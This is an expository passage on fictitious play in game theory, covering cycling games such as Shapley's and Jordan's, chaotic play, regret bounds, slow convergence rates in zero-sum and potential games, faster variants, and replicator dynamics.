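In a symmetric zero-sum game, Q is always zero, which gives the earlier result. If the game has an interior evolutionarily stable strategy, Q is negative whenever b and x differ, so the regret shrinks faster. Hofbauer and Sigmund add that the result extends to nonlinear payoffs, which arise when more than two players interact.

In rock-paper-scissors, Q equals −(w − 1)/2 times the squared length of b − x. The condition therefore holds when w is above 1, meaning that a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts. If w is below 1, Q is positive and can outweigh −R, so the frequencies may cycle instead of converging.

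With w = 2, the continuous path reaches the equilibrium in finite time. The best action earns 0 against itself, so as the mixture moves towards that action, the highest deviation payoff falls in proportion to 1/t. If the path starts from pure rock at t = 1, that payoff is 2/t. The three deviation payoffs always add up to w − 1 = 1, so the highest is at least 1/3, and it equals 1/3 only at the centre. Since 2/t falls to 1/3 at t = 6, the path must reach the centre by then.

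The discrete process, again starting with rock, plays rock once, paper twice and scissors three times, and then cycles through the actions forever, playing each for three rounds at a time, whereas the runs with w = 1 keep growing. After 897 rounds its regret is 0.002, about a tenth of the regret after 900 rounds with w = 1.

### Smoothed fictitious play

In stochastic fictitious play, which Fudenberg and Kreps introduced in 1993, players choose randomly, with better actions more likely. Usually, the probability of action a is proportional to e^(u_a(x)/τ), where a smaller τ brings the choice closer to a strict best response. Small changes in the frequencies then cause only small changes in behaviour, so ties no longer matter, and when the frequencies converge, so do the players' choice probabilities. The smoothing introduces a small bias because the rule maximises expected payoff plus τ times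 the entropy of the choice, a measure of its randomness that is at most ln n for n actions. At a resting point of the one-mixture version, the regret is therefore at most τ ln n, or about 0.011 for three actions and τ = 0.01. Hofbauer and Sigmund report convergence results for zero-sum games, games with a common payoff, and games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy. In symmetric zero-sum games, the smoothed dynamics have a single resting point even if the game has a range of equilibria, so the smoothing also selects one equilibrium where the original rule might move among them.

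## Games where fictitious play cycles

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a game with three actions per player in which fictitious play doesn't find an equilibrium. Robinson's theorem and the early results for two-by-two games had suggested that it might find one in every game.

### Shapley's game

Each player chooses 1, 2 or 3. The first player wants to match the second, while the second wants to be one ahead of the first, counting 1 as the number after 3. Wu and colleagues write the game with payoffs of 0 and 1. In the table, the first player picks the row, and each cell lists that player's payoff first.

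| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability one third and earn 1/3 on average.

Under fictitious play, the first player chooses the second player's most frequent action, and the second player chooses the number after the first player's most frequent action. If both start with 1 and ties go to the lower number, they play (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3), (3,1) and then (1,1) again. They stay at successive pairs for 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 17, 26, 39, 58 and 86 rounds, and so on.

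The run of (3,3) shows why the runs get longer. It lasts until the first player has played 3 as often as 2. When the run of (1,1) ended, the first player had played 1 and 3 about equally often. The run of (1,2) then put 1 ahead of 3 by its own length, and the run of (2,2) brought 2 level with 1. The run of (2,3) added its own length to the lead of 2 over 3. The run of (3,3) must therefore be as long as the runs of (1,2) and (2,3) together.

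The same argument applies to every run, so each run is as long as the previous run plus the one three runs earlier, with two more rounds from ties and overshoots, as in 86 = 58 + 26 + 2. The growth factor λ therefore approaches the solution of λ³ = λ² + 1, which is about 1.466. A lap of six runs takes about 9.9 times as long as the lap before.

Because of this constant factor, the latest run always makes up about 32% of all rounds played so far, so it shifts the frequencies by as much as earlier runs did. The share of rounds in which a player has chosen any one action swings forever between about 13% and 59%.

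### The triangle in rock-paper-scissors

The same thing happens with a single mixture in rock-paper-scissors with w = 1/2. During a run of rock, rock's total payoff stays the same, paper's rises by w per round and scissors' falls by 1 per round. Scissors was about level with rock when the run began, so after n rounds it is about n behind. The next run is paper, during which scissors gains w per round and needs about n/w rounds to catch up. Each run is therefore about 1/w times as long as the last, or twice as long here.

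Starting with rock, the runs last 1, 4, 10, 22, 46, 94 and 190 rounds. Each run after the first is twice as long as the previous one, plus two rounds for overshooting.

| total rounds | last run | rock, paper, scissors played | regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 scissors | 1, 4, 10 | 0.187 |
| 37 | 22 rock | 23, 4, 10 | 0.173 |
| 83 | 46 paper | 23, 50, 10 | 0.161 |
| 177 | 94 scissors | 23, 50, 104 | 0.151 |
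| 367 | 190 rock | 213, 50, 104 | 0.148 |

In the limit, each run is as long as all earlier play combined, so it doubles the total number of rounds and moves the mixture halfway towards the current best response. At the end of a rock run, the latest runs of rock, scissors and paper have lengths in the ratio 4:2:1, as do the runs in every earlier lap. The mixture therefore approaches (4,1,2)/7. A paper run then moves it halfway to the paper corner, to (2,4,1)/7, a scissors run moves it to (1,2,4)/7, and a rock run returns it to (4,1,2)/7.

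At (4,1,2)/7, rock and paper both earn 0 and scissors earns −1/2. The average payoff is (2/7) × (−1/2) = −1/7, so the regret is 1/7, or about 0.143. On the way to the next corner, the best payoff stays at 0 while the average falls to −9/56 and then returns to −1/7. Regret on the triangle therefore stays between 1/7 and 9/56, or about 0.161.

Hofbauer and Sigmund find the corners for any w below 1 by setting two deviation payoffs to zero. If rock and paper both earn nothing, then

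−x2 + w x3 = 0 and w x1 − x3 = 0

so x3 = w x1 and x2 = w² x1. The corner is (1, w², w) divided by 1 + w + w², and the other two corners are its rotations. This is the Shapley triangle, and similar loops in other games are known as Shapley polygons.

In continuous time, as in the earlier example with w = 2, the highest of the three deviation payoffs moves towards zero, and the three add up to w − 1. If w is below 1, the highest payoff is zero on a triangle of mixtures, so the process approaches this triangle. The triangle's corners move to the centre as w rises to 1, and at w = 1 the highest payoff can be zero only if all three are. If w is above 1, the highest payoff is always positive, so there is no such triangle.

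By contrast, the runs in the earlier zero-sum example, where w = 1, grew by only two rounds each time. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact counts after 9k² rounds as 3k² − 2k, 3k² and 3k² + 2k. The gaps between the counts grow more slowly than the total, so the frequencies converge.

Fictitious play can cycle and still produce a useful approximate equilibrium. Regret on the triangle is (1 − w)(x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3), which is at most (1 − w)/3. With w = 0.9 the mixture never converges, but its regret eventually stays below about 0.034, which is low enough for an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.05.

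### Jordan's three-player game

In 1993 J. S. Jordan found a cycle in a game with only two actions per player. Three players each choose heads or tails. The first wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. A player earns 1 for succeeding and 0 for failing. In the only equilibrium, each player flips a fair coin and succeeds half the time.

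From three heads, the players move through runs of HHH, HHT, HTT, TTT, TTH and THH, then start again. The third player switches to tails once the first player has played more heads than tails. The first player keeps playing heads through the HHT and HTT runs, then changes to tails. The third player switches back only when these tails have cancelled the first player's lead in heads, so the TTT run is as long as the previous two together. The same rule applies to every run, so apart from ties, the run lengths grow like the Fibonacci numbers, by a factor of about 1.618 per run. The first player's share of heads swings between about 19% and 81%.

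To compare the two games, we can draw an arrow from each combination of actions to every combination that one player would prefer to switch to. *Preference graphs* (2025) shows that Shapley's game has the smallest two-player diagram in which an arrow leaves every combination and there are no loops of four combinations. Excluding loops of four also determines the arrows in Jordan's game.

When fictitious play cycles through four action pairs, as in matching pennies, the frequencies of play still converge. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, show that in continuous time every lap of such a cycle takes equally long, so each lap makes up a smaller share of the history than the last. Vijay Krishna and Tomas Sjöström proved in 1998 that for longer cycles, the frequencies generically don't converge to an equilibrium in two-player games where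 the equilibrium uses every action.

### Chaotic play

Fictitious play can also fail to converge without cycling. Sparrow, van Strien and Harris (2007), in *Fictitious Play in 3×3 Games*, added a parameter β between −1 and 1 to Shapley's game. The first player also earns β for being one ahead of the second, and the second loses β if the two choices match. Setting β = 0 gives Shapley's game, and for every β the equilibrium puts probability one third on each action.

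| β | typical long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| below 0.618 | Shapley's cycle |
| 0.618 | convergence to the equilibrium |
| 0.618 to 0.915 | erratic play |
| above 0.915 | a different cycle of six pairs |

The first threshold is exactly (√5 − 1)/2. At this value, the game has the same best responses as a zero-sum game, so fictitious play converges, although play follows no repeating order. Above 0.915, each player ends up trying to be one ahead of the other.

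A sequel, *Fictitious Play in 3×3 Games* (van Strien and Sparrow, 2009), proved that some of the erratic play is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point lead to different behaviour later. The players "dither", each switching back and forth between two actions for a long time before one of them brings in a third. For any list of times with long gaps that change gradually, there is a starting point from which every second introduction of a third action happens within four moves of its listed time. Simulations suggest that, for some intermediate values of β, almost every starting point leads to chaos.

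When β is between 0 and 0.618, Shapley's cycle attracts all paths near the cycle, but infinitely many exceptional paths reach the equilibrium. One successful run therefore doesn't show that fictitious play will reach the equilibrium from other starting points.

### A guarantee without convergence

Vincent Conitzer showed in 2009 that fictitious play limits the players' regret even when it never settles. In a two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1, neither player's regret after t rounds exceeds

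(t + 1)/(2t)

which approaches 1/2. Goldberg, Savani and colleagues (2011), in *On the Approximation Performance of Fictitious Play in Finite Games*, explain why. The action that a player chose in round s was a best response to the opponent's first s − 1 actions. Another action can do better only in the remaining t − s + 1 rounds, by at most 1 in each, so the chosen action falls short by at most (t − s + 1)/t on average. Averaging this over all the actions the player has chosen gives Conitzer's bound.

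Players in a finite game must reuse actions, and an old choice of rock, for instance, is as good as a recent one if rock is a best response now. Goldberg and colleagues show that this reuse doesn't improve the bound much in the worst case. They construct games with 4n actions in which play eventually cycles through the last 2n actions forever, with each run slightly longer than the one before. The most recent n actions make up nearly all of the history, but no single action has a large share. As n grows, the regret that persists approaches 1/2.

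Their games are symmetric, and both players choose the same action in every round, so the result also applies to the one-mixture rule. The best polynomial-time method in the survey by Li and colleagues achieves a regret slightly above 1/3, so fictitious play has a weaker guarantee. But it can do much better than its guarantee in small games. On the triangle for w = 1/2, for example, its regret is at most 11% of the payoff range.

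### Payoffs along a cycle

A cycle can keep fictitious play from finding an equilibrium and still give the players good payoffs. Ostrovski and van Strien (2013), in *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play*, compared the payoffs from continuous-time fictitious play with those from Nash equilibrium. At each moment, a player uses the action with the highest total payoff against the opponent's past play. That total therefore grows at the rate the player earns payoff, so the player's average payoff approaches the highest average that any fixed action would have earned against the same play.

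In Shapley's game, the players' average payoffs swing between about 0.41 and 0.59, always above the equilibrium payoff of 1/3. In rock-paper-scissors with w = 1/2, two players who start with the same action tie in every round and earn 0, more than the equilibrium payoff of −1/6. Because their choices are correlated, they avoid mismatches, which would lower their average payoff. If they drew their actions independently from the same frequencies, they would earn −1/7 or less.

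This correlation also explains why no fixed action would have earned either player noticeably more over the whole history, even though the regret of their mixture stays above 1/7. Ostrovski and van Strien show that continuous fictitious play always approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, the joint distributions under which no player would gain by switching to a fixed action. But a Nash equilibrium requires independent mixed strategies, and each player's action frequencies alone don't preserve the correlation.

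They also prove that for every β between 0 and 1, both players do better than in equilibrium unless play converges to it. The first player's three deviation payoffs add up to 1 + β, so the highest is at least (1 + β)/3, which is the equilibrium payoff. A similar calculation works for the second player.

This advantage depends partly on how we choose the payoffs. Giving a player a bonus that depends only on the opponent's action leaves all best responses unchanged, but it can change whether the cycle or the equilibrium gives the higher payoff. Ostrovski and van Strien prove that such bonuses can make fictitious play better than equilibrium for both players in any two-player game whose only equilibrium uses every action. By searching random games, they also found one in which both players do worse, with average payoffs of about −0.5 and −0.25 on an eight-step cycle, compared with 0 in equilibrium.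 They conjecture that games like this make up at most 1% of those with payoffs between 0 and 1.

### Are cycling games exotic?

Small changes in the payoffs do not remove Shapley's cycle, even though these games look specially designed. Van Strien and Sparrow prove that, for β between 0 and 0.618, the cycle persists under any sufficiently small change to all 18 payoffs. The chaotic paths above 0.618 also persist under such changes.

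Suppose each win and loss in rock-paper-scissors can have a different size, and ties are still worth 0. By the catching-up argument, a lap grows by a factor of the product of the three losses divided by the product of the three wins. Fictitious play therefore cycles whenever the product of the losses is larger, and making one win slightly more valuable doesn't stop the cycling unless it raises the product of the wins to at least that of the losses.

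Biggar and Papadimitriou give a general test for cycles. Between switches, each action's total payoff changes at a constant rate, so the totals after a lap of the cycle are a fixed matrix times the totals before it. For the cycle to attract nearby paths, the matrix's largest eigenvalue must be greater than 1 and larger in absolute value than all the others, and the corresponding run lengths must be positive. This eigenvalue is the growth factor per lap, about 9.9 in Shapley's game and 17.9 in Jordan's.

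They also prove that a cycle longer than four always passes the test if no arrow leads out of it. No arrows lead out of Shapley's or Jordan's cycles, so these cycles persist under any change of payoffs that preserves each player's preferences between actions.

It is harder to say how common such games are. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) studied randomly generated two-player games in which players take turns responding to the opponent's last action. With 30 actions each and uncorrelated payoffs, 84% of games had at least one cycle of best responses. With 10 actions each and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, 97.3% did.

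They then ran fictitious play and five other learning rules on 1,000 games with 20 actions. Each rule failed to converge more often when cycles made up a larger share of a game's best-response structure. Fictitious play failed less often than expected from this share, because it can converge to equilibria in which players randomise.

The percentages therefore don't measure how often fictitious play fails. They include harmless loops of four. Cycles also become more common as the players' interests become more opposed, yet fictitious play always converges in zero-sum games, where those interests are fully opposed. The games people want to solve may also differ from random ones. Congestion games, for example, have a potential, so fictitious play converges in all of them.

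Fictitious play may usually fail to converge to equilibria in which both players use every action. Hofbauer and Sigmund report a conjecture that, in a two-player game with separate strategies for the players, an isolated equilibrium of this kind can be stable under continuous fictitious play only if the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. Rock-paper-scissors with w = 2 is not equivalent to a zero-sum game, so if the conjecture is true, the game's equilibrium is unstable when the two players keep separate counts, even though the one-mixture rule converges to it.

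## How fast fictitious play converges

Robinson's theorem guarantees that fictitious play reaches any desired accuracy in a zero-sum game, but it doesn't give the number of rounds needed. For decades, many researchers expected that making the error ten times smaller would take about a hundred times as many rounds. Since 2025 they have known of games where it takes a thousand times as many, and they now have examples where the increase is ten thousand times, a hundred thousand times, and so on for every higher power of ten.

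### The duality gap and Karlin's conjecture

We can measure the error by the players' total gain from deviating, the quantity V in the convergence proof for zero-sum games. It is usually called the duality gap:

gap = A(b, y) − A(x, c)

As before, b is a best response to y and c is a best response to x, so the gap is the sum of the two players' regrets. When both players use the same mixture in a symmetric zero-sum game, the gap is twice either player's regret.

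Robinson's induction removes one action at a time, and working through it gives an upper bound on the gap. With m actions for one player and n for the other, the gap after t rounds is at most a constant times

t^(−1/(m+n−2))

where the constant depends on the game. With ten actions each, the exponent is −1/18, so halving this bound takes 2¹⁸ = 262,144 times as many rounds.

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap shrinks like t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game, so that halving it takes only four times as many rounds. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, list some reasons to expect this. Closely related methods have this rate, and in continuous-time fictitious play the gap shrinks even faster, like 1/t.

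### Where the square root comes from

In a symmetric zero-sum game where both players make the same choices, we call the most that any single action would have earned against all play so far the best total. The gap is twice the best total divided by t. The best total can never fall, because the chosen action has the best total and earns nothing against itself, so its total stays the same.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors (w = 1), the totals for rock, paper and scissors after t = 9k² rounds are 2k, −4k and 2k. The gap is therefore 4k/(9k²) = 4/(9k), which equals (4/3)/√t because √t = 3k.

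A run of rock comes next. Rock's total stays at 2k while paper's rises by one per round from −4k, so paper takes the lead after 6k + 1 rounds. The runs of paper and scissors that follow last 6k + 3 and 6k + 5 rounds and end with the best total at 2k + 2. The number of rounds in each run is about three times the best total, but three runs raise that total by only 2. The best total therefore grows in proportion to √t. Reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 18,000 rounds, and a gap of 0.001 takes about 1.8 million.

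The same reasoning covers some larger games. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, studied games in which one player pays the other only when both choose the same action, with a positive amount set for each action. If each player breaks ties by a fixed order of preference, play alternates between two kinds of phase. Over each pair of phases, t times the gap grows by at most a constant, and the pair lasts at least as many rounds as the value of that product at its start. The gap therefore shrinks at Karlin's rate for any number of actions.

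*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves the same rate for rock-paper-scissors with any number of actions arranged in a circle. Each action beats one neighbour, loses to the other and ties with the rest, and the stakes can differ from pair to pair. The result holds for any tie-breaking rule, provided both players start with the same strategy and make the same choices.

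### Slow convergence through ties

Daskalakis and Pan refuted the strong form of the conjecture, which allows ties to be broken in whichever way makes convergence slowest. In their game, each player chooses one of n actions, and the column player pays the row player 1 if the choices match and nothing otherwise. With a suitable choice at every tie, the gap shrinks only like t^(−1/n).

The three-action construction builds on the two-action game, where fictitious play converges at rate t^(−1/2). Let G be t times the gap. Suppose the row player has used all three actions equally often, while the column player has used action 3 most.

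1. The row player, who wants to match, keeps choosing 3. The column player chooses 1 and 2 until all three of the column player's counts are equal. This takes 3G rounds and leaves G unchanged.
2. The row player has now used 3 more than the other actions, so the column player still avoids it. The row player is indifferent at first and also switches to 1 and 2. They play the two-action game at its slowest for about 6G rounds, until the row player's counts are equal again. This adds an amount proportional to √G.

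G therefore grows by about √G every 9G rounds, so it grows like t^(2/3). Dividing by t gives a gap of order t^(−1/3). The construction for four actions uses the three-action game in the same way, and so on for more actions.

Abernethy and colleagues proved Karlin's rate for a class of games that includes this one when ties are broken in a fixed order, so the slowness comes entirely from how ties are broken. In simulations by Daskalakis and Pan, random tie-breaking also gave Karlin's rate in this game and in games with random payoffs. The weak form of the conjecture, which assumes fixed or random tie-breaking, remained plausible.

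### Slow convergence without ties

Wang disproved the weak form in 2025 with a ten-action game in which no ties occur after the first round and the gap shrinks like t^(−1/3). Nine of the actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors.

The players use only one block at a time. While they play in block 1, every round raises the totals in block 2 and lowers those in block 3, by amounts that depend on the action. Once an action in block 2 has the highest total, play moves to that block. Play in block 2 then raises the totals in block 3 and lowers those in block 1, and play in block 3 raises the totals in block 1 and lowers those in block 2.

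In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the best total rises slowly because the runs keep getting longer. Run length depends on the differences between the three totals. In Wang's game, play in two of the blocks shrinks these differences in the third, so the third has shorter runs when play returns to it. The best total then rises faster than it would in a single uninterrupted game.

The k-th phase resembles ordinary rock-paper-scissors from about round 36k² to about round 144k², so it lasts about 108k² rounds and raises the best total by about 4k. The first k phases together take roughly 36k³ rounds and bring the best total to roughly 2k². The gap after t rounds is therefore about 1/(9k), or 0.37 t^(−1/3).

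Both players choose the tenth action only once, at the start. Its payoffs give the other nine actions the totals needed for the first phase, with small offsets that prevent later ties. Payoffs among those nine actions are at most 1 in absolute value, as in rock-paper-scissors. By Wang's formulas, reaching a gap of 0.001 takes more than 50 million rounds, compared with 1.8 million for rock-paper-scissors.

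In November 2026, Abernethy and colleagues' paper on arbitrarily slow convergence extended the result to every whole number k ≥ 2. It constructs games with (k+1)² − 5 actions in which the gap shrinks like t^(−1/k). Therefore, no single negative power of t bounds the gap in all zero-sum games, even when there are no ties after the first round. The researchers developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and checked the proof in the proof language Lean.

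Abernethy and colleagues build each game from one copy of the previous game, plus actions that reset it. Coupling several copies instead would make the number of actions grow exponentially. The first step turns rock-paper-scissors into a game with rate t^(−1/3).

In stage q, the players go through q laps of rock-paper-scissors, numbered q to 2q − 1, with runs that lengthen from lap to lap. This takes on the order of q² rounds and raises the best total by about q. An endpoint action then takes the lead for one round. Next, six reset actions change the totals of rock, paper and scissors until their differences are those needed for lap q + 1, which also takes on the order of q² rounds. After q stages, the number of rounds t is of order q³ and the best total is of order q², so the gap is of order 1/q, or t^(−1/3).

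The payoffs are fixed, so they must make the endpoint action take the lead at the right moment. Rock earns 0, −1 and 1 against rock, paper and scissors, while the endpoint action earns 0, −2 and 2. Each lap contains one more round of scissors than of paper, so the endpoint action gains one point on rock per lap. It starts the stage just far enough behind to take the lead when the last lap ends. Three of the reset actions then lower the totals of all the old actions, and the other three raise them to the required pattern.

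In general, the step from k to k + 1 adds one endpoint action and 2(k + 1) reset actions. Each stage then lasts on the order of q^k rounds and raises the best total by about q^(k−1). After q stages, t is therefore of order q^(k+1), while the gap is still of order 1/q. As in Wang's game, one extra action sets up the initial totals.

All of these games are symmetric and zero-sum, so their payoff tables are skew-symmetric, meaning that one action's payoff against another is the negative of the other's payoff against it. Both players make the same choices, and the slow rates also apply to the one-mixture version of fictitious play.

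The slow rates in the newer family may have little practical effect. If we scale the payoffs of the 11-action game to lie between −1 and 1, the gap approaches 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ × t^(−1/3). It drops below 0.001 after just over 2,000 rounds, long before the slow rate matters. The scaled gap is this small partly because the setup action has payoffs of up to three million before scaling, while no other payoff exceeds 7.5. In the 20-action game, the first stage alone takes about 10⁶⁷ rounds, so the simulations had to process long stretches of play at once, using exact arithmetic. Abernethy and colleagues do not claim that such extreme payoffs are necessary, and Wang's game has a rate of t^(−1/3) without them.

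With n actions, the slowest known rate without ties is roughly t^(−1/√n). Robinson's bound allows rates as slow as t^(−1/(2n−2)), and nobody knows where the true worst case lies between the two. There is also no general description of the games in which Karlin's rate holds. According to Markakis and Santorinaios, Karlin's conjecture is still open for random games, where simulations support it.

### Potential games can take far longer

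Fictitious play always converges in potential games, but it can take much longer than in the zero-sum examples. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) constructs two-player games in which both players receive the same payoff. The version with four actions has the following payoffs.

| | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 | column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
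| row 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| row 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| row 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| row 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is row 2 and column 3, where both players earn 7. The positive payoffs form a spiral from 1 at the bottom left to 7 near the centre, and each step changes only the row or only the column. If the players start at 1 and take turns responding to each other's latest action, they reach 7 after six switches.

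Fictitious play follows the same spiral, but the players respond to the whole history of play. If they break ties by choosing the lower-numbered action, they earn payoffs of 1 to 6 for 1, 2, 7, 27, 136 and 816 rounds respectively, and first earn 7 in round 990. The next action on the spiral earns only one more per round than the current one, but it has to make up the current action's entire accumulated total. A stage with payoff v therefore lasts about v times as long as the one before.

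With six actions, the spiral runs from 1 to 11, and by the same calculation play first reaches the equilibrium in about round 4.6 million. For n actions, Panageas and colleagues prove a lower bound of order 4ⁿ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴ on the number of rounds, under any tie-breaking rule. Choosing the starting pair at random reduces the expected number of rounds by a factor of at most about n².

The bound applies when we want a small regret. In the four-action game, each player's regret just before round 990 is about 0.19, less than 3% of the highest payoff. That might be good enough for some purposes, even though the two players have not yet played their equilibrium strategies in the same round.

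More players can make convergence even slower. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) gives a potential game with n players and two actions each in which fictitious play takes at least 2^(c·2ⁿ) rounds to reach a regret of 1/2ⁿ, for some constant c > 0. The payoff table covers 2ⁿ combinations of actions, so the number of rounds is exponential in the table's size.

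They also show that a large family of smoother methods can take exponentially long in two-player potential games. These methods choose the mixed strategy that maximises the total past payoff minus a penalty, which usually discourages putting too much probability on one action. A well-known example is multiplicative weights, which makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its total payoff. The proof covers methods where the weight on past payoffs stays constant or shrinks more slowly than 1/t, so it does not cover smoothed fictitious play with a fixed τ, where that weight shrinks like 1/t. By contrast, gradient methods can find equilibria of potential games to moderate accuracy in polynomial time.

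### Faster variants

Small changes to fictitious play can make it converge much faster in zero-sum games. Optimistic fictitious play counts the latest round twice when computing the best response, which amounts to predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action.

In rock-paper-scissors with w = 1, starting with rock and breaking ties in favor of the lowest-numbered move, the one-mixture version plays rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors and rock. All three totals are then zero, and play repeats paper, scissors, rock forever. The best total never exceeds 1, so the gap is at most 2/t. The gap is therefore at most 0.001 by round 2,000, while the original rule needs about 1.8 million rounds to reach that level.

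An action earns nothing against itself, so its total doesn't change in a round when it is played. The original rule plays the action that led before the round, so the best total can only rise or stay the same. The optimistic rule plays the action predicted to lead after the round. If the prediction is correct, the new best total is that action's unchanged total, which was no higher than the previous best. The best total can therefore rise only when the prediction is wrong.

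*Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves that under optimistic fictitious play the gap shrinks like 1/t in zero-sum games with two actions per player and a single equilibrium in which both players randomise. The result holds for any tie-breaking rule. For larger games the paper has only experiments. Over 10,000 rounds of two games with 15 actions, t times the gap stayed bounded under the optimistic rule but grew roughly like √t under the original one.

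Lazarsfeld and colleagues also examined alternating updates, which Brown used and which seemed faster in Robinson's examples. Even with these updates, the players' total regret in matching pennies grows at least like √t over t rounds from nearly every starting point in a certain range, so alternating updates alone don't guarantee a faster rate.

In anticipatory fictitious play, which Alex Cloud, Albert Wang and Wesley Kerr proposed, each player works out the opponent's next action under the original rule, adds it to the history, and responds to the result. This takes two best-response calculations per round. In the rock-paper-scissors example, it makes exactly the same choices as the optimistic rule. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) concludes from theory and simulations of zero-sum games that the variant is "virtually always preferable" to the original. It leaves open when this advantage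 carries over to reinforcement learning, where programs learn good responses by trial and error.

Markakis and Santorinaios change the size of the step instead. Their greedy version moves the frequencies towards the best responses by the step that makes the gap smallest, but it can get stuck. From pure rock, that step leads to one third rock and two thirds paper, where paper and scissors are tied as best responses. If the method picks paper, any further step towards it makes the gap larger, so the method stays where it is. Almost greedy fictitious play therefore requires every step to be at least some small number δ, which is enough to break the tie.

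Markakis and Santorinaios prove that the gap shrinks at a rate of 1/(κt), where κ depends on the game, until it reaches a floor of order √(δ/κ). Their proof requires the ratio of the best action's lead over the next best to the current gap to be at least κ at every point the method visits. But near a tie, the lead can be arbitrarily small while the gap is still large. They could not bound κ, so a reader cannot use the theorem to work out how many steps a given game will need.

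Their experiments are more encouraging. In games with n actions and random payoffs, the gap after t steps was roughly n/t, for both n = 50 and n = 500. Each step of almost greedy fictitious play takes longer than in the original method because the program must search for the best step size. Even so, it reached a gap of 10⁻⁴ in just over 4 seconds in a game with 50 actions, while the original took about 195 seconds. The choice of δ limits the final accuracy. With δ = 10⁻⁴, the gap in rock-paper-scissors stopped shrinking just below 0.01.

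## Replicator dynamics as an equilibrium finder

Replicator dynamics changes all the probabilities in the mixture at once, according to how much each action earns, whereas fictitious play moves the mixture towards one action at a time, the current best response. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced replicator dynamics in 1978 as a model of natural selection. In this model, the mixture describes a large population in which each individual plays a single action. An action spreads when it earns more than average, because its players leave more offspring. We can also use replicator dynamics as an algorithm by starting from some mixture, following the rule, and checking the regret wherever the mixture settles.

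### The equation and the update

In continuous time, each probability grows at a rate equal to its action's advantage over the average:

dx_a/dt = x_a (u_a(x) − ū(x))

A computer has to take separate steps. The usual update multiplies each probability by its deviation payoff and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

x_a(t+1) = x_a(t) (u_a(x) + c) / (ū(x) + c)

The constant c, which Hofbauer and Sigmund call a background payoff, is added to every payoff to keep the new probabilities nonnegative. A larger c also shortens the step. The formula changes x_a by x_a (u_a − ū)/(ū + c), which is an Euler step of length 1/(ū + c) for the continuous equation.

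In rock-paper-scissors with w = 2, the payoffs at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) are 1/4, 3/4 and 0. With c = 1, the next mixture is (10, 7, 4)/21. With c = 4, it is (34, 19, 16)/69, which is in the same direction from the starting mixture but less than a third as far away.

### Absent actions never return

An action with probability zero keeps probability zero, whatever it would earn. A mixture is therefore a resting point whenever all the actions in use earn the same. In *Replicator Dynamics*, Sorin (2020) describes the resting points as the equilibria of all the games we can make by deleting actions. Every corner of the simplex is a resting point. If we start rock-paper-scissors with only rock and paper in use, the path converges to the paper corner, although a single player there could gain w by switching to scissors.

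We should therefore start with a positive probability on every action. The continuous equation then never brings a probability to exactly zero, but the path can still spend a long time near a resting point that is not an equilibrium. Suppose action A's payoff is always 0.01 higher than action B's, and A starts with a probability of one in a million. A's probability is still only about 2% after 1,000 units of time, and it reaches 50% after 1,382. A program that stops when the mixture barely moves could easily stop too soon.

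*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies a stricter convergence test to paths from 1,000 random starts. A path counts as converged only if its mixtures at times 50,000 and 100,000 nearly agree and, at both times, no action, even one that has almost disappeared, earns more than 10⁻⁶ above the average.

Another remedy is to keep adding a little of every action. With n actions and a small inflow ε, Hofbauer and Sigmund use the equation

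dx_a/dt = x_a (u_a(x) − ū(x) − nε) + ε

At a resting point, u_a − ū equals nε − ε/x_a, so the regret is below nε. A variant of Brouwer's theorem shows that such a point exists, and letting ε go to zero gives another proof that every game has an equilibrium. The path may still circle the resting point without reaching it.

### Stable points and Nash equilibria

A resting point is stable if paths that start close enough to it stay close. It is asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. Four facts, together known as the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory, connect these properties with symmetric Nash equilibria:

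- Every equilibrium is a resting point.
- Every strict equilibrium, where any other action would earn strictly less, is asymptotically stable.
- If a path that starts with all actions in use converges, its limit is an equilibrium.
- Every stable resting point is an equilibrium.

The third fact matters most for computation. If some action earned more than the average at the limit, its probability would grow near the limit at a rate above some positive constant, so the path could not stay there. If the path converges, its limit is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence.

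John Maynard Smith's evolutionarily stable strategy gives a sufficient condition for stability. As before, u(p, q) is the payoff for playing p against q. A mixture x* is evolutionarily stable if every other mixture y meets one of two conditions:

- u(y, x*) < u(x*, x*), so y does worse against x*.
- u(y, x*) = u(x*, x*) and u(y, y) < u(x*, y), so y does equally well against x* but worse against itself.

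When a population plays an evolutionarily stable strategy, a small group playing a different strategy earns less than the rest and dies out. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is asymptotically stable under the continuous replicator equation, and one that uses all the actions attracts every path that starts in the interior. Many games have no evolutionarily stable strategy.

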